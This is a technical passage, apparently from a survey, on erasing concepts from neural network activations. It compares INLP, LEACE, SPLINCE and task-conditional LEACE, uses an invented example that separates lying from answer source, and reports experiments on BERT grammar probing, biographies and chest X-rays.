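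INLP then removes the direction of the second probe, which replaces the first number with half the difference between the two. Suppose a lie classifier reads the first number and the researcher doesn't retrain it. For a clearly long lie, it now gets (1 − 3) / 2 = −1, which used to mean an honest answer. Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes or damages the target features in this way, that later projections can't repair them, and that enough projections can shrink the whole activation to zero.

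Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept. In a synthetic dataset, the target was whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. They lengthened the sentences with number words to varying degrees, so that the two labels agreed in anywhere from 50% of sentences (no correlation) to nearly all of them. They trained the classifier on sentences that all had the same length label, so it had no reason to use length, and removing length should have left it unaffected. Instead, its accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of agreement, and fell faster when the agreement was higher. Repeated projection eventually removes the target as well, and correlation can't be the only cause, since accuracy also collapsed when the labels were uncorrelated.

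In three real datasets, the collapse depended more clearly on correlation. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of agreement above 50%. In two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% at those levels.

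Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In the synthetic data with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, INLP had made the classifier more dependent on sentence length. Changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any projection.

The classifiers in these tests were frozen, so some of the damage could come from moving information to places they didn't use. Ravfogel and colleagues' own results show that retraining doesn't always recover what was lost. They used INLP to remove race, as indicated by dialect, from a network that predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, and then retrained its last layer.

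| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Accuracy rises down the middle column because race predicts sentiment better as the imbalance grows. If INLP had removed only information about race, accuracy in the bottom row should have returned to about 76%. It fell 9 points below that, which suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment, even though Ravfogel and colleagues trained each probe within a single sentiment class. One possible reason is that they trained the network on the same imbalanced tweets, so it may have encoded race and sentiment along shared directions.

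### Does LEACE avoid this?

Kumar and colleagues expect any method based on probing classifiers to fail in similar ways. LEACE uses averages over all the examples instead of training a classifier, so a few borderline cases have little influence. In the length example, suppose 2% of answers are borderline. The difference between the average long answer and the average short one is then 0.04 in the lie number and 5.92 in the length number. LEACE therefore removes a direction that is almost entirely length, whereas the widest-margin probe gives the two numbers equal weight. LEACE also removes only one dimension for a two-class concept, while Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes to remove gender from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model.

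This answers the objection that the probe finds the wrong direction. It doesn't help when the target and the concept are correlated throughout the data, because the true difference between the class averages then includes the target. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE made no estimation error, and accuracy still fell from 93% to 74%. The number of dimensions removed is also a poor measure of the damage. In the earlier example of an activation that encodes only lying, removing one direction reduced lie detection to chance.

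Kumar and colleagues tested a different approach, adversarial removal, which trains a model to do its task while preventing a probe from predicting the concept. Their results show where the extra loss comes from. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at roughly the rate at which target and concept agreed, instead of at 50%. This would happen even if the model had lost only the concept's own features, because the target alone predicts the concept that well. Linear guardedness also requires removing this indirect link, which the researcher can do only by changing the target's features.

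The best-known test of these methods on real text uses 393,423 short biographies of people in 28 professions. Researchers erase gender from BERT's representation of each biography, then measure how well a classifier still predicts the profession. They also measure the true-positive gap, which is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession, combined over all professions. Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier reported that INLP lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% and the gap from 0.184 to 0.095.

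These figures favour LEACE, but the baselines differ, so the set-ups were not the same. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the biography test and found almost the same accuracy with mean projection (75.2%) as with INLP (74.7%), so using fewer projections made little difference there. LEACE's 2-point loss is also ambiguous. Gender helps to predict profession in this data, so a successful correction would cause some loss. The rest could be information about the work itself. An average over 28 professions might also hide larger losses in those where nearly everyone has the same gender, since gender and profession overlap most there.

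Erasure should do little harm to performance when the concept and the target are uncorrelated, and some evidence supports this. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove language from document embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. The task was to find the summary of the same Swiss court case in another language. Because every case appeared in both languages, language didn't predict which case a summary described. Erasure improved the search in every comparison except one where the results were already perfect. According to the paper, the eraser could still have removed information that other tasks need.

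Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, propose a direct measure of the damage:

interference = 1 − (target score after erasing the concept) / (target score before)

The score is how much a fitted probe improves on a constant guess. With squared error as the loss, interference in the two-dimensional example is 0.56, so erasing source removes more than half of what a linear probe could explain about lying.

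Pont and Garth also transform the activations before erasure so that the concept and the target share less information. This raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 percentage points across their datasets and erasure methods, with similar amounts of concept information remaining. Much of the overlap in practice may therefore come from how a model arranges its activations, which a researcher can change. In the two-dimensional example, however, the arrangement is already ideal, and the interference comes entirely from the correlation between lying and source in the data.

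### Nonlinear readers

Linear guardedness doesn't prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering a concept. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After mean projection, its accuracy was 81.6%. A nonlinear support vector machine scored at chance on the INLP vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier doesn't show that the concept is gone.

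A researcher who erases the source from activations and then trains a linear probe on them needs only a guarantee that no linear classifier can recover it. Erasing the source inside a running model requires a stronger guarantee, because the model's later layers are nonlinear and may be able to reconstruct it.

Shao and colleagues tried to close this gap by applying SAL to nonlinear features of the activations, such as products of pairs of their values. The result no longer has the format of the original activations, so any classifier that uses it must take the new features as input.

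More recent work has focused on what else nonlinear erasure removes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations onto a limited number of dimensions in which the classes have similar distributions. Recovering the concept gets steadily harder as the number of dimensions falls, but the discarded dimensions may also contain the target. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti erase the concept gradually and measure how much of the target remains at each stage. They find that less of the target is lost in more capable models, whose representations better separate it from the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains one network to produce a representation that is independent of the concept, and another to reconstruct the original activation from that representation and the concept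 label. The paper also proves guarantees against nonlinear predictors recovering the concept.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that perfectly erasing a concept may remove other information. We can calculate the minimum loss for the lie data. If the edited activations contain no trace of source, any lie detector that uses only them must flag the same share of answers, p, in both datasets. The true shares are 80% in role-play and 20% in trivia, so the detector is wrong on at least |p − 0.8| of the role-play answers and |p − 0.2| of the trivia answers. These error rates average at least 30% for any p, so no such detector can exceed 70% accuracy, even if the model originally represented lying perfectly. Linear guardedness imposes no such limit. With little enough noise, a probe on x₁ − 0.6x₂ would still almost always be right.

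## What can be learned from a model's behaviour after a concept is erased?

A probe can show that a property is decodable from a model's activations, but the model may never use it. Amnesic probing tests for use by erasing the property while the model runs and measuring how its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that a model that uses a property for a task should do worse at the task when the property is erased. If erasing it makes little or no difference, the property probably contributes little.

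A drop in performance can be attributed to the loss of the property only if the edit removed nothing else that the model needs, and unchanged performance rules out reliance on the property only if the edit removed it completely. Barez and colleagues list both conditions as assumptions of the method and note that erasure may meet neither in practice.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

BERT learned to predict hidden words from the words around them. Elazar and colleagues hid no words in their first experiment, so BERT only had to reproduce the word at each position, which it did about 94% of the time. They used INLP to erase one grammatical property at a time from the last layer's activations, then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

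| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions | Word accuracy after erasure, with labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (e.g. subject, object) | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
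| Named entity (e.g. person, place) | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.12% to 61.92%. Erasing phrase boundaries didn't lower it, although a probe could detect them far better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities are important for predicting words, and that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure. The researchers don't rank the properties by importance, because the number of directions erased ranged from 22 to 738.

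### What the two controls exclude

Almost any edit can disrupt a model, so the first control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. For coarse part of speech, removing the 264 directions that INLP chose lowered BERT's accuracy by 32.2 percentage points, compared with only 4.5 for 264 random directions.

The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves only 30. Both edits nearly destroyed BERT's ability to predict words, so we can learn little about grammar from the difference between 7.05% and 12.31%.

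Erasing random directions controls for the number of directions removed, but not for their overlap with other features the model uses. Suppose the activations in the invented lie data encode only lying, and the model's last layer uses them to label answers as lies or honest with 92% accuracy. Erasing source deletes the lie direction, as calculated earlier, so accuracy falls to 50%. One random direction out of hundreds would barely overlap with the lie direction, so erasing it would leave accuracy near 92%. The control would then support the false conclusion that the model uses source. A closer control would erase a made-up concept that correlates with lying as strongly as source does.

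In the second control, which Elazar and colleagues call selectivity, they gave the erased labels back to the model. They attached 32 extra numbers to each edited activation, learned separately for each value of the property, and retrained the layer that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the label is enough to make up for whatever INLP removed. With dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.78%, and they accept that INLP must have removed other features too.

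With coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.26%, higher than before the erasure. Retraining with added labels also raises an unedited BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would be about 97% or 98%, not 94%. Coarse part of speech reaches that level, while fine part of speech falls about 5 points short.

Even full recovery doesn't show that the model used the label, because a label can substitute for something correlated with it. In the invented case, adding the source labels back would raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, since source predicts lying. The missing 12 points would be a sign that the erasure had also removed something else. But if 90% of the lies came from role-play and 90% of the honest answers from trivia, source labels alone would give 90% accuracy, which is almost full recovery, even if the model never used source.

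The labels can also supply information that the model never had. Elazar and colleagues hid each word and had BERT predict it. Accuracy was 56.98% without any edit and 66.49% after they erased coarse part of speech and added the true tags back, presumably in part because a true tag narrows down the possible words.

### The same test with smaller edits

The *LEACE* paper repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags, erasing them from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the activations (the number of independent dimensions in which they vary) by 360, but probes could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE reduced the rank by only 17, which is enough to make 18 class averages equal.

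The two methods also disagreed about where part of speech matters. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The paper points out that it is hard to attribute INLP's effect to part of speech when INLP removes hundreds of dimensions. However, the choice of eraser may not fully explain the disagreement, because Elazar and colleagues also used INLP and found the largest effect at layer 11, a loss of 41 points. They measured the loss relative to removing random directions, which may have cancelled out some of the damage caused by the size of the edit.

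In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran both controls with all three erasure methods. They tested the three properties for which they could obtain the original data, again with every word visible.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random directions | With labels added back |
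|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% | 87.06% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% | 96.75% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% | 96.58% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% | 92.23% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% | 96.81% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% | 96.83% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% | 96.56% |
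| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% | 96.80% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% | 96.79% |

INLP failed the first control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm than removing the chosen ones. Mean projection and LEACE passed it every time, and accuracy recovered more fully with these methods when the researchers added the labels back.

INLP's failure is partly a problem with the control. Removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing. The resulting accuracy of 4.67% is probably what BERT gets by predicting the same word every time, and Elazar and colleagues recorded the same figure after removing 820 directions. INLP's directions overlap much more. In the version of the rerun with hidden words, removing 900 of them reduced the rank by only 440. Removing the same number of random directions therefore didn't match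 the size of INLP's edit.

The better methods support the original conclusion that BERT's predictions depend on something related to part of speech, but they greatly reduce the estimated effect. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered word accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 21.2 for INLP in the same study and 32.2 in the original. The estimate still depends on the method. Probes for dependency labels had the same accuracy, 14.33%, after mean projection and LEACE, yet mean projection lowered word accuracy by twice as much (14.6 points against 7.3). These figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report getting similar results when they repeated some of the runs.

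### Erasing a concept at every layer

When a researcher edits one layer, later layers may restore the concept. The *LEACE* paper therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the input to every layer. The researcher fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs the edited activations through that layer, and fits the next eraser to the result. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model wouldn't work reliably, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because, according to the paper, using it on multiple layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

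The paper scrubbed part of speech from the LLaMA and Pythia families of language models, using tags that another program assigned. It measured the loss in bits per byte, which is the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions for each byte of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
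| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| *Comparison: predicting from token frequency alone* | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing with LEACE added 1.04 bits to LLaMA's loss, and scrubbing with SAL added 2.55. Both methods remove all linear information about the part-of-speech tags, so more than half of SAL's effect must have another cause. The paper concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech.

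LEACE could have the same problem to a lesser degree. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66 on Pythia's data. After LEACE, Pythia 6.9B scored 3.57, which is worse. Missing information alone can't explain this, since a model without any information about context could still predict from token frequencies. The edit probably also gave later layers activations unlike any in training, so they processed the remaining information badly. LLaMA 7B scored 1.73, which neither shows this problem nor rules it out.

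### Did the model use the concept or something correlated with it?

As with lying and source, even a precise eraser can't separate part of speech from features that accompany it in ordinary language.

One such feature is the identity of the word. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech and asked BERT to predict hidden words, its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". They concluded that part of speech matters more for classes with few members. But erasing the tag may also remove much of what identifies a determiner. English has few determiners, and "the" and "a" account for most of their uses, so the average activation for determiners is close to the average for those two words. Nouns are so varied that their average carries little information about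 any particular noun. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the same contrast with LEACE, which lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners and not at all on nouns, so INLP's excess projections don't explain it.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) calls this ambiguity the Rashomon effect. If erasing property A and erasing property B change a model's behaviour in the same way, the experiment can't show which one the model used. The model may even have used neither. Kumar and colleagues, for example, damaged classifiers by erasing a concept the classifiers had never relied on. The BERT results are good evidence that the model uses information in directions that vary with part of speech, but much weaker evidence that it uses part of speech itself.

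Researchers can narrow the possibilities by measuring how an edit changed several properties before they look at the model's behaviour. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, define completeness as how fully an edit changes the intended property, and selectivity as how little it changes others. This selectivity is a score from 0 to 1, unlike the control of the same name. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [hidden word] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The intended property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun nearest the verb.

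They measured both with validation probes, which they trained on separate sentences chosen so that the two properties were uncorrelated. Without that step, a probe for one noun's number could partly rely on the other's. If p is the probability that a validation probe gives to "plural" after an erasure, then

completeness = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

averaged over the test sentences. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the other probe's prediction, divided by the largest change possible. The harmonic mean of the two scores is the edit's reliability.

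In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. RLACE, which searches for a small set of directions to remove, scored 0.30 and 0.78. AlterRep scored 1.00 and 0.72. It uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each activation across their boundaries so that a singular subject looks plural. Canby and colleagues call this a counterfactual edit and conclude that such edits are more reliable than erasure. They suggest that the problem is the idea of erasure. Replacing "boy" with "boys" makes a sentence's subject plural, but no English sentence has a subject with no number, so an erased activation corresponds to no possible input.

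This is a good reason to be cautious about erasure, but INLP's low completeness score has two possible interpretations. A score of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave about 83% probability, on average, to one of the two values. INLP had left the information in place if those predictions matched the original subjects. But the score would be the same if the probe predicted "plural" with 83% confidence for every sentence, and then its predictions would contain no information about the original subject. Canby and colleagues suggest that the probes may behave oddly on erased activations because they were never trained on any.

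Unlike the two original controls, the selectivity score directly tests for damage to a correlated property. However, it covers only the properties the researcher thought to measure, and this experiment measured only one.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) has since used these scores to compare four counterfactual edits on two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The paper's own method makes the edit without a probe, by changing the activation in the direction that most increases the model's preference for one word, such as "are", over another, such as "is". On sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, it scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.94 for selectivity on both models.

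An edit designed to change the output can't show that the model used grammatical number to produce it, because the output would change whether or not the model used number. For such an edit, completeness measures only whether number also changed. The selectivity scores also depend on the comparison property. In one set of sentences, where that property was the type of preposition near the verb, all four methods scored a perfect 1.00 on both models. If the preposition type hardly varied in those sentences, no edit could have damaged it much.

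Another way to test erasure is to compare the effect it estimates with a known causal effect. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic medical posts from an explicit causal model in which a disease causes symptoms and the symptoms determine the text. To measure how much a symptom affects a classifier's diagnosis, they changed the symptom, let the change spread through the causal model, regenerated the post, and recorded the new diagnosis. They then estimated the same effects with other methods, including erasure with LEACE. LEACE had an average error of 0.65, where 0 is perfect, and ordered the effects of different changes correctly 46% of the time, about as often as chance. The best method, which matched each post with a similar one that had the changed symptom, had an error of 0.36 and ordered 75% correctly.

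LEACE did better at identifying which symptoms matter most overall, finding two of the top three for one model. The benchmark measures what happens when a symptom changes in the text, along with everything else that changes as a result, so an erasure could correctly show what a model uses internally and still score badly. But the results suggest that researchers shouldn't treat the drop after an erasure as an estimate of how much a concept in the text affects the output.

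### When erasure changes nothing

The null result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last layer, so it doesn't show that BERT never uses them. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use them in earlier layers and stop using them by the last. When they hid the words and erased boundaries from earlier layers, accuracy fell, most at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and at layer 6 for the end.

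Later layers can rebuild a property that has been erased from an earlier one. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn. Probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasures in the second half of the network.

LEACE doesn't prevent this kind of recovery. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used it to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after the model's first block of layers. A linear probe explained 90% of the variance in that measure before the erasure and none immediately after it. But after a single attention step, in which the model combines information from different positions in the input, a new probe did almost as well as the original. An unchanged final output would therefore have shown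 very little about whether the model needed information about spatial extent.

The same experiment also makes a positive result harder to interpret. Erasing spatial extent made redshift harder to decode, and redshift's decodability only partly recovered in later layers. Spatial extent was almost fully decodable again by then, so its absence can't easily explain the remaining loss. The eraser may have removed some information about redshift directly, or the model may have needed spatial extent at the point where it was missing.

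Models can also compensate for an edit without rebuilding the property. When researchers delete part of a model, later parts often change their output in a way that preserves some of the original behaviour, an effect known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that self-repair can make the deleted part look less important than it is. The paper argues that some later parts counteract an earlier part even in the intact model, and stop doing so when that part is deleted. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and a later part responds by subtracting 3. Deleting the first part removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 2.

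The number of directions removed also affects whether a model can recover from an edit. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, removing a single concept direction during the second pass had no effect on the answers, because later passes rebuilt what was missing. Removing ten directions did change the answers, so the single-direction edit had understated how much the second pass contributed. But an edit that removes more directions is more likely to remove something unrelated, which is the objection to INLP.

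*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the parts of a model that normally perform a task, then looks for other parts that have become important because they compensate for the loss. A researcher who finds no effect from erasing a concept could similarly look for a backup and erase the concept there too. Concept scrubbing erases the concept at every layer, so the model can't use a linear copy that an earlier layer has rebuilt. If the model still performed normally after scrubbing, that would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't need linear information about the concept, though it could still be using a nonlinear encoding.

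## Can a covariate be erased while the correlated target is kept?

LEACE, SAL and mean projection use only the covariate's labels, so they also remove any part of the target that lies along the covariate's direction. A researcher who has labels for both the covariate and the target can also require that the edit leave the target's relation to the activations unchanged.

### A projection with two constraints

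In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters introduced an edit of this kind, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version). SPLINCE multiplies the centred activations by a projection matrix P, which must satisfy

P Cov(X, Z) = 0

P Cov(X, W) = Cov(X, W)

where X is the activation, Z the covariate and W the target. The first equation gives linear guardedness, as in LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between activation and target exactly. With two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so the average lie stays as far from the average honest answer as before, and in the same direction. Among all the edits that meet both constraints, SPLINCE changes the activations least.

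A projection maps points that differ only along its kernel to the same point in its range. LEACE and SPLINCE have the same kernel, which lies along the covariance with the covariate, but SPLINCE uses a range that contains the covariance with the target. Its kernel and range are not perpendicular, even after whitening, which makes the projection oblique.

For two-class labels the formula is short. After whitening, let a be the activation's covariance with source and b its covariance with lying. LEACE changes a whitened activation v to

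v − a (aᵀv) / (aᵀa)

while SPLINCE changes it to

v − a (cᵀv) / (cᵀa), where c = a − b (aᵀb) / (bᵀb)

LEACE and SPLINCE both subtract a multiple of a from the activation v. In LEACE, the multiple depends on v's component along a. In SPLINCE, it depends on v's component along c, the part of a that is perpendicular to b. An activation that lies exactly along b has no component along c, so SPLINCE doesn't change it.

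If a and b are parallel, c is zero and no edit can meet both constraints. This happens in the earlier example where the activations encode only lying, so the source direction is the lying direction. The researcher then has to give up one of the constraints. If a and b are nearly parallel, the edit exists, but it divides by a small number and greatly magnifies some of the noise.

The two-dimensional lie example, where x₁ encodes lying and x₂ encodes source, shows the effect of SPLINCE's second constraint. Both LEACE and SPLINCE leave only the feature x₁ − 0.6x₂. LEACE puts 0.86 times this feature in the first coordinate, where the gap between the averages for lies and honest answers shrinks from 1 to 0.55. SPLINCE puts 1.56 times the feature there, which restores the gap to 1 but also increases the noise to 1.8 times its original size. Because the two classes overlap far more after either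 edit, a new lie probe is only 74% accurate, compared with 93% before.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the biographies described earlier, with gender as the covariate and profession as the target. They report that it outperformed the erasers they compared it with and removed gender with minimal damage to information about profession.

### When the choice of projection matters

Theorem 2 of *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* limits what SPLINCE can do. If two projections have the same kernel, and the researcher refits a linear classifier without regularization after each, the two classifiers make the same predictions.

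A linear classifier with weights θ, applied to a projected activation Px, computes θᵀPx. This equals (Pᵀθ)ᵀx, so it is also a linear classifier on the original activation x, with weights Pᵀθ. Across all θ, the vectors Pᵀθ are exactly those perpendicular to the kernel of P. The range of P affects only which θ produces which vector. Changing the range while keeping the kernel can stretch the projected activations, but it can't separate two activations that P maps to the same point. Two projections with the same kernel therefore allow the same set of classifiers, and refitting finds the same best one.

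LEACE, mean projection and SPLINCE all have the same kernel for a two-class covariate. He et al. compared LEACE and SPLINCE on chest X-rays and found that the AUC of retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009, although the probes used some regularization. SPLINCE therefore offers almost no advantage to a researcher testing whether activations carry linear information about lying after source is removed. To keep more of the target for a refitted linear probe, the researcher has to erase a different direction or change the activations beforehand, as Pont and Garth do.

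Regularization makes the range matter because it penalizes large weights. In the two-dimensional example, the surviving feature is about twice as large after SPLINCE as after LEACE, so a probe needs about half the weight to use it, and a penalty on squared weights is about a quarter as large.

The range matters most when nothing is refitted, as when a researcher edits a running language model whose later layers stay fixed. Suppose a later part of the model uses only x₂ to detect lying, because lies usually come from role-play. It is right 75% of the time. After LEACE, the second coordinate is −0.23(x₁ − 0.6x₂) plus a constant. High values now indicate honesty, so the same part of the model is right only 26% of the time. After SPLINCE, it is right 74% of the time.

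This matters for amnesic probing, where a drop in performance after LEACE could come from damage to the target that a retrained layer would have repaired. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE also outperformed other erasers on WinoBias, a benchmark where a model must link a pronoun to one of two occupations.

### Two kinds of guardedness that conflict

The 74% accuracy in the example comes from the first constraint, global guardedness, which applies to every global eraser. Within-class guardedness would instead require the average activation to be the same for role-play lies and trivia lies, and the same for role-play and trivia honest answers. The earlier theorem by He and colleagues shows that if target and covariate are associated, no set of activations can satisfy both constraints and still have different averages for lies and honest answers.

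Let g₁ be the average of any linear score of the edited activations over lies, and g₀ its average over honest answers, and suppose that neither depends on source. Lies make up 80% of role-play answers and 20% of trivia answers, so the score averages 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀ on role-play and 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀ on trivia. The difference is 0.6(g₁ − g₀), where 0.6 is β, the difference in the frequency of lies between the two sources. Global guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score can't distinguish lies from honest answers on average.

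An eraser that keeps a linear lie signal under global guardedness must therefore add a difference between sources within at least one class, to offset the difference that lying creates. SPLINCE restores the full lie signal, so it must add a larger difference than LEACE does. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate originally had the same average for role-play lies and trivia lies. These averages differ by 0.52 after LEACE and by 0.94 after SPLINCE.

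He and colleagues prove that a version of the conflict remains even for nonlinear methods that make the activations fully independent of the covariate. If a score computed from these activations is also independent of the covariate within each class, the score must be independent of the target. Fairness researchers already knew this result as the incompatibility of two definitions of a fair classifier.

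Global erasure can also leave information about the covariate within each target class, even when target and covariate are unrelated. Suppose lying and source are independent coin flips, and the activation records only whether they agree. Nobody can infer anything about the source from the activation alone, but anyone who also knows whether the answer is a lie can work out the source exactly.

### Predicting the cost

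He and colleagues use the same argument to predict how much global erasure will lower a linear probe's AUC. The AUC depends on how the probe ranks the two answers in each pair of one lie and one honest answer. In the invented data, 64% of these pairs contain a role-play lie and an honest trivia answer, 4% contain a trivia lie and an honest role-play answer, and 32% contain two answers from the same source.

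In the simplest case, erasure only adds an offset to one source's scores. The offset doesn't affect pairs from the same source, since both scores move together. For the other pairs, the predicted AUCs are

role-play lie against honest trivia answer: Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

trivia lie against honest role-play answer: Φ((1 + β)Δ / √2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Δ is the gap between lies and honest answers from the same source, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Without the offset, both would be Φ(Δ / √2). The formulas assume normally distributed scores with equal spread in all four groups and an equal gap in both sources, though He and colleagues also give a version for unequal gaps.

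For x₁ in the lie data, Δ is about 2.8 and β is 0.6. The AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.79 for the 64% of pairs that follow the association, and rises to nearly 1 for the 4% that go against it. The overall AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. A researcher can calculate this before erasing anything, because the AUC for same-source pairs in the raw activations gives Δ.

The prediction also implies that a probe will have the most trouble telling typical lies from typical honest answers after global erasure, because the association between lying and source previously helped separate them.

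### Erasing only within classes

He et al. propose enforcing guardedness within each target class instead of globally. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), calculates the covariance between the activations and the covariate separately in each target class. It then removes the resulting directions, at most two for two-class labels, with the smallest possible change to the activations. The overall covariance splits into a within-class part and a part that runs through the target (see the earlier section on regression), and TC-LEACE removes only the within-class part.

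TC-LEACE needs target labels for fitting, but the result is one fixed edit that researchers can apply to new activations without knowing their class. In the two-dimensional example, source covaries only with x₂ within each class. TC-LEACE therefore leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with a scaled copy of x₁.

| Edit | Accuracy of a new lie probe | AUC for telling role-play lies from trivia lies |
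|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.98 |
| LEACE or SPLINCE | 74% | 0.85 |
| TC-LEACE | 92% | 0.50 |

TC-LEACE does better than the global erasers on both measures. In exchange, someone who sees x₁ can still correctly guess the source of an answer 75% of the time.

### Chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested this trade-off on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The target was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the covariate was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77. They treated the tube as private information about past treatment. The tube is also a known shortcut for classifiers, which can detect it instead of the collapsed lung.

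The activations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The researchers fitted the erasers and probes on some patients and tested them on others. For the tube, they used linear and nonlinear probes that also received the diagnosis, and measured how well the probes ranked images with the same diagnosis.

| AUC | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
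| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the linear probe's loss, and within each diagnosis it left the tube about as readable as LEACE did. The nonlinear probe lost only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the information about pneumothorax was still in the activations, in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. Neither eraser did much to stop a nonlinear probe from detecting the tube.

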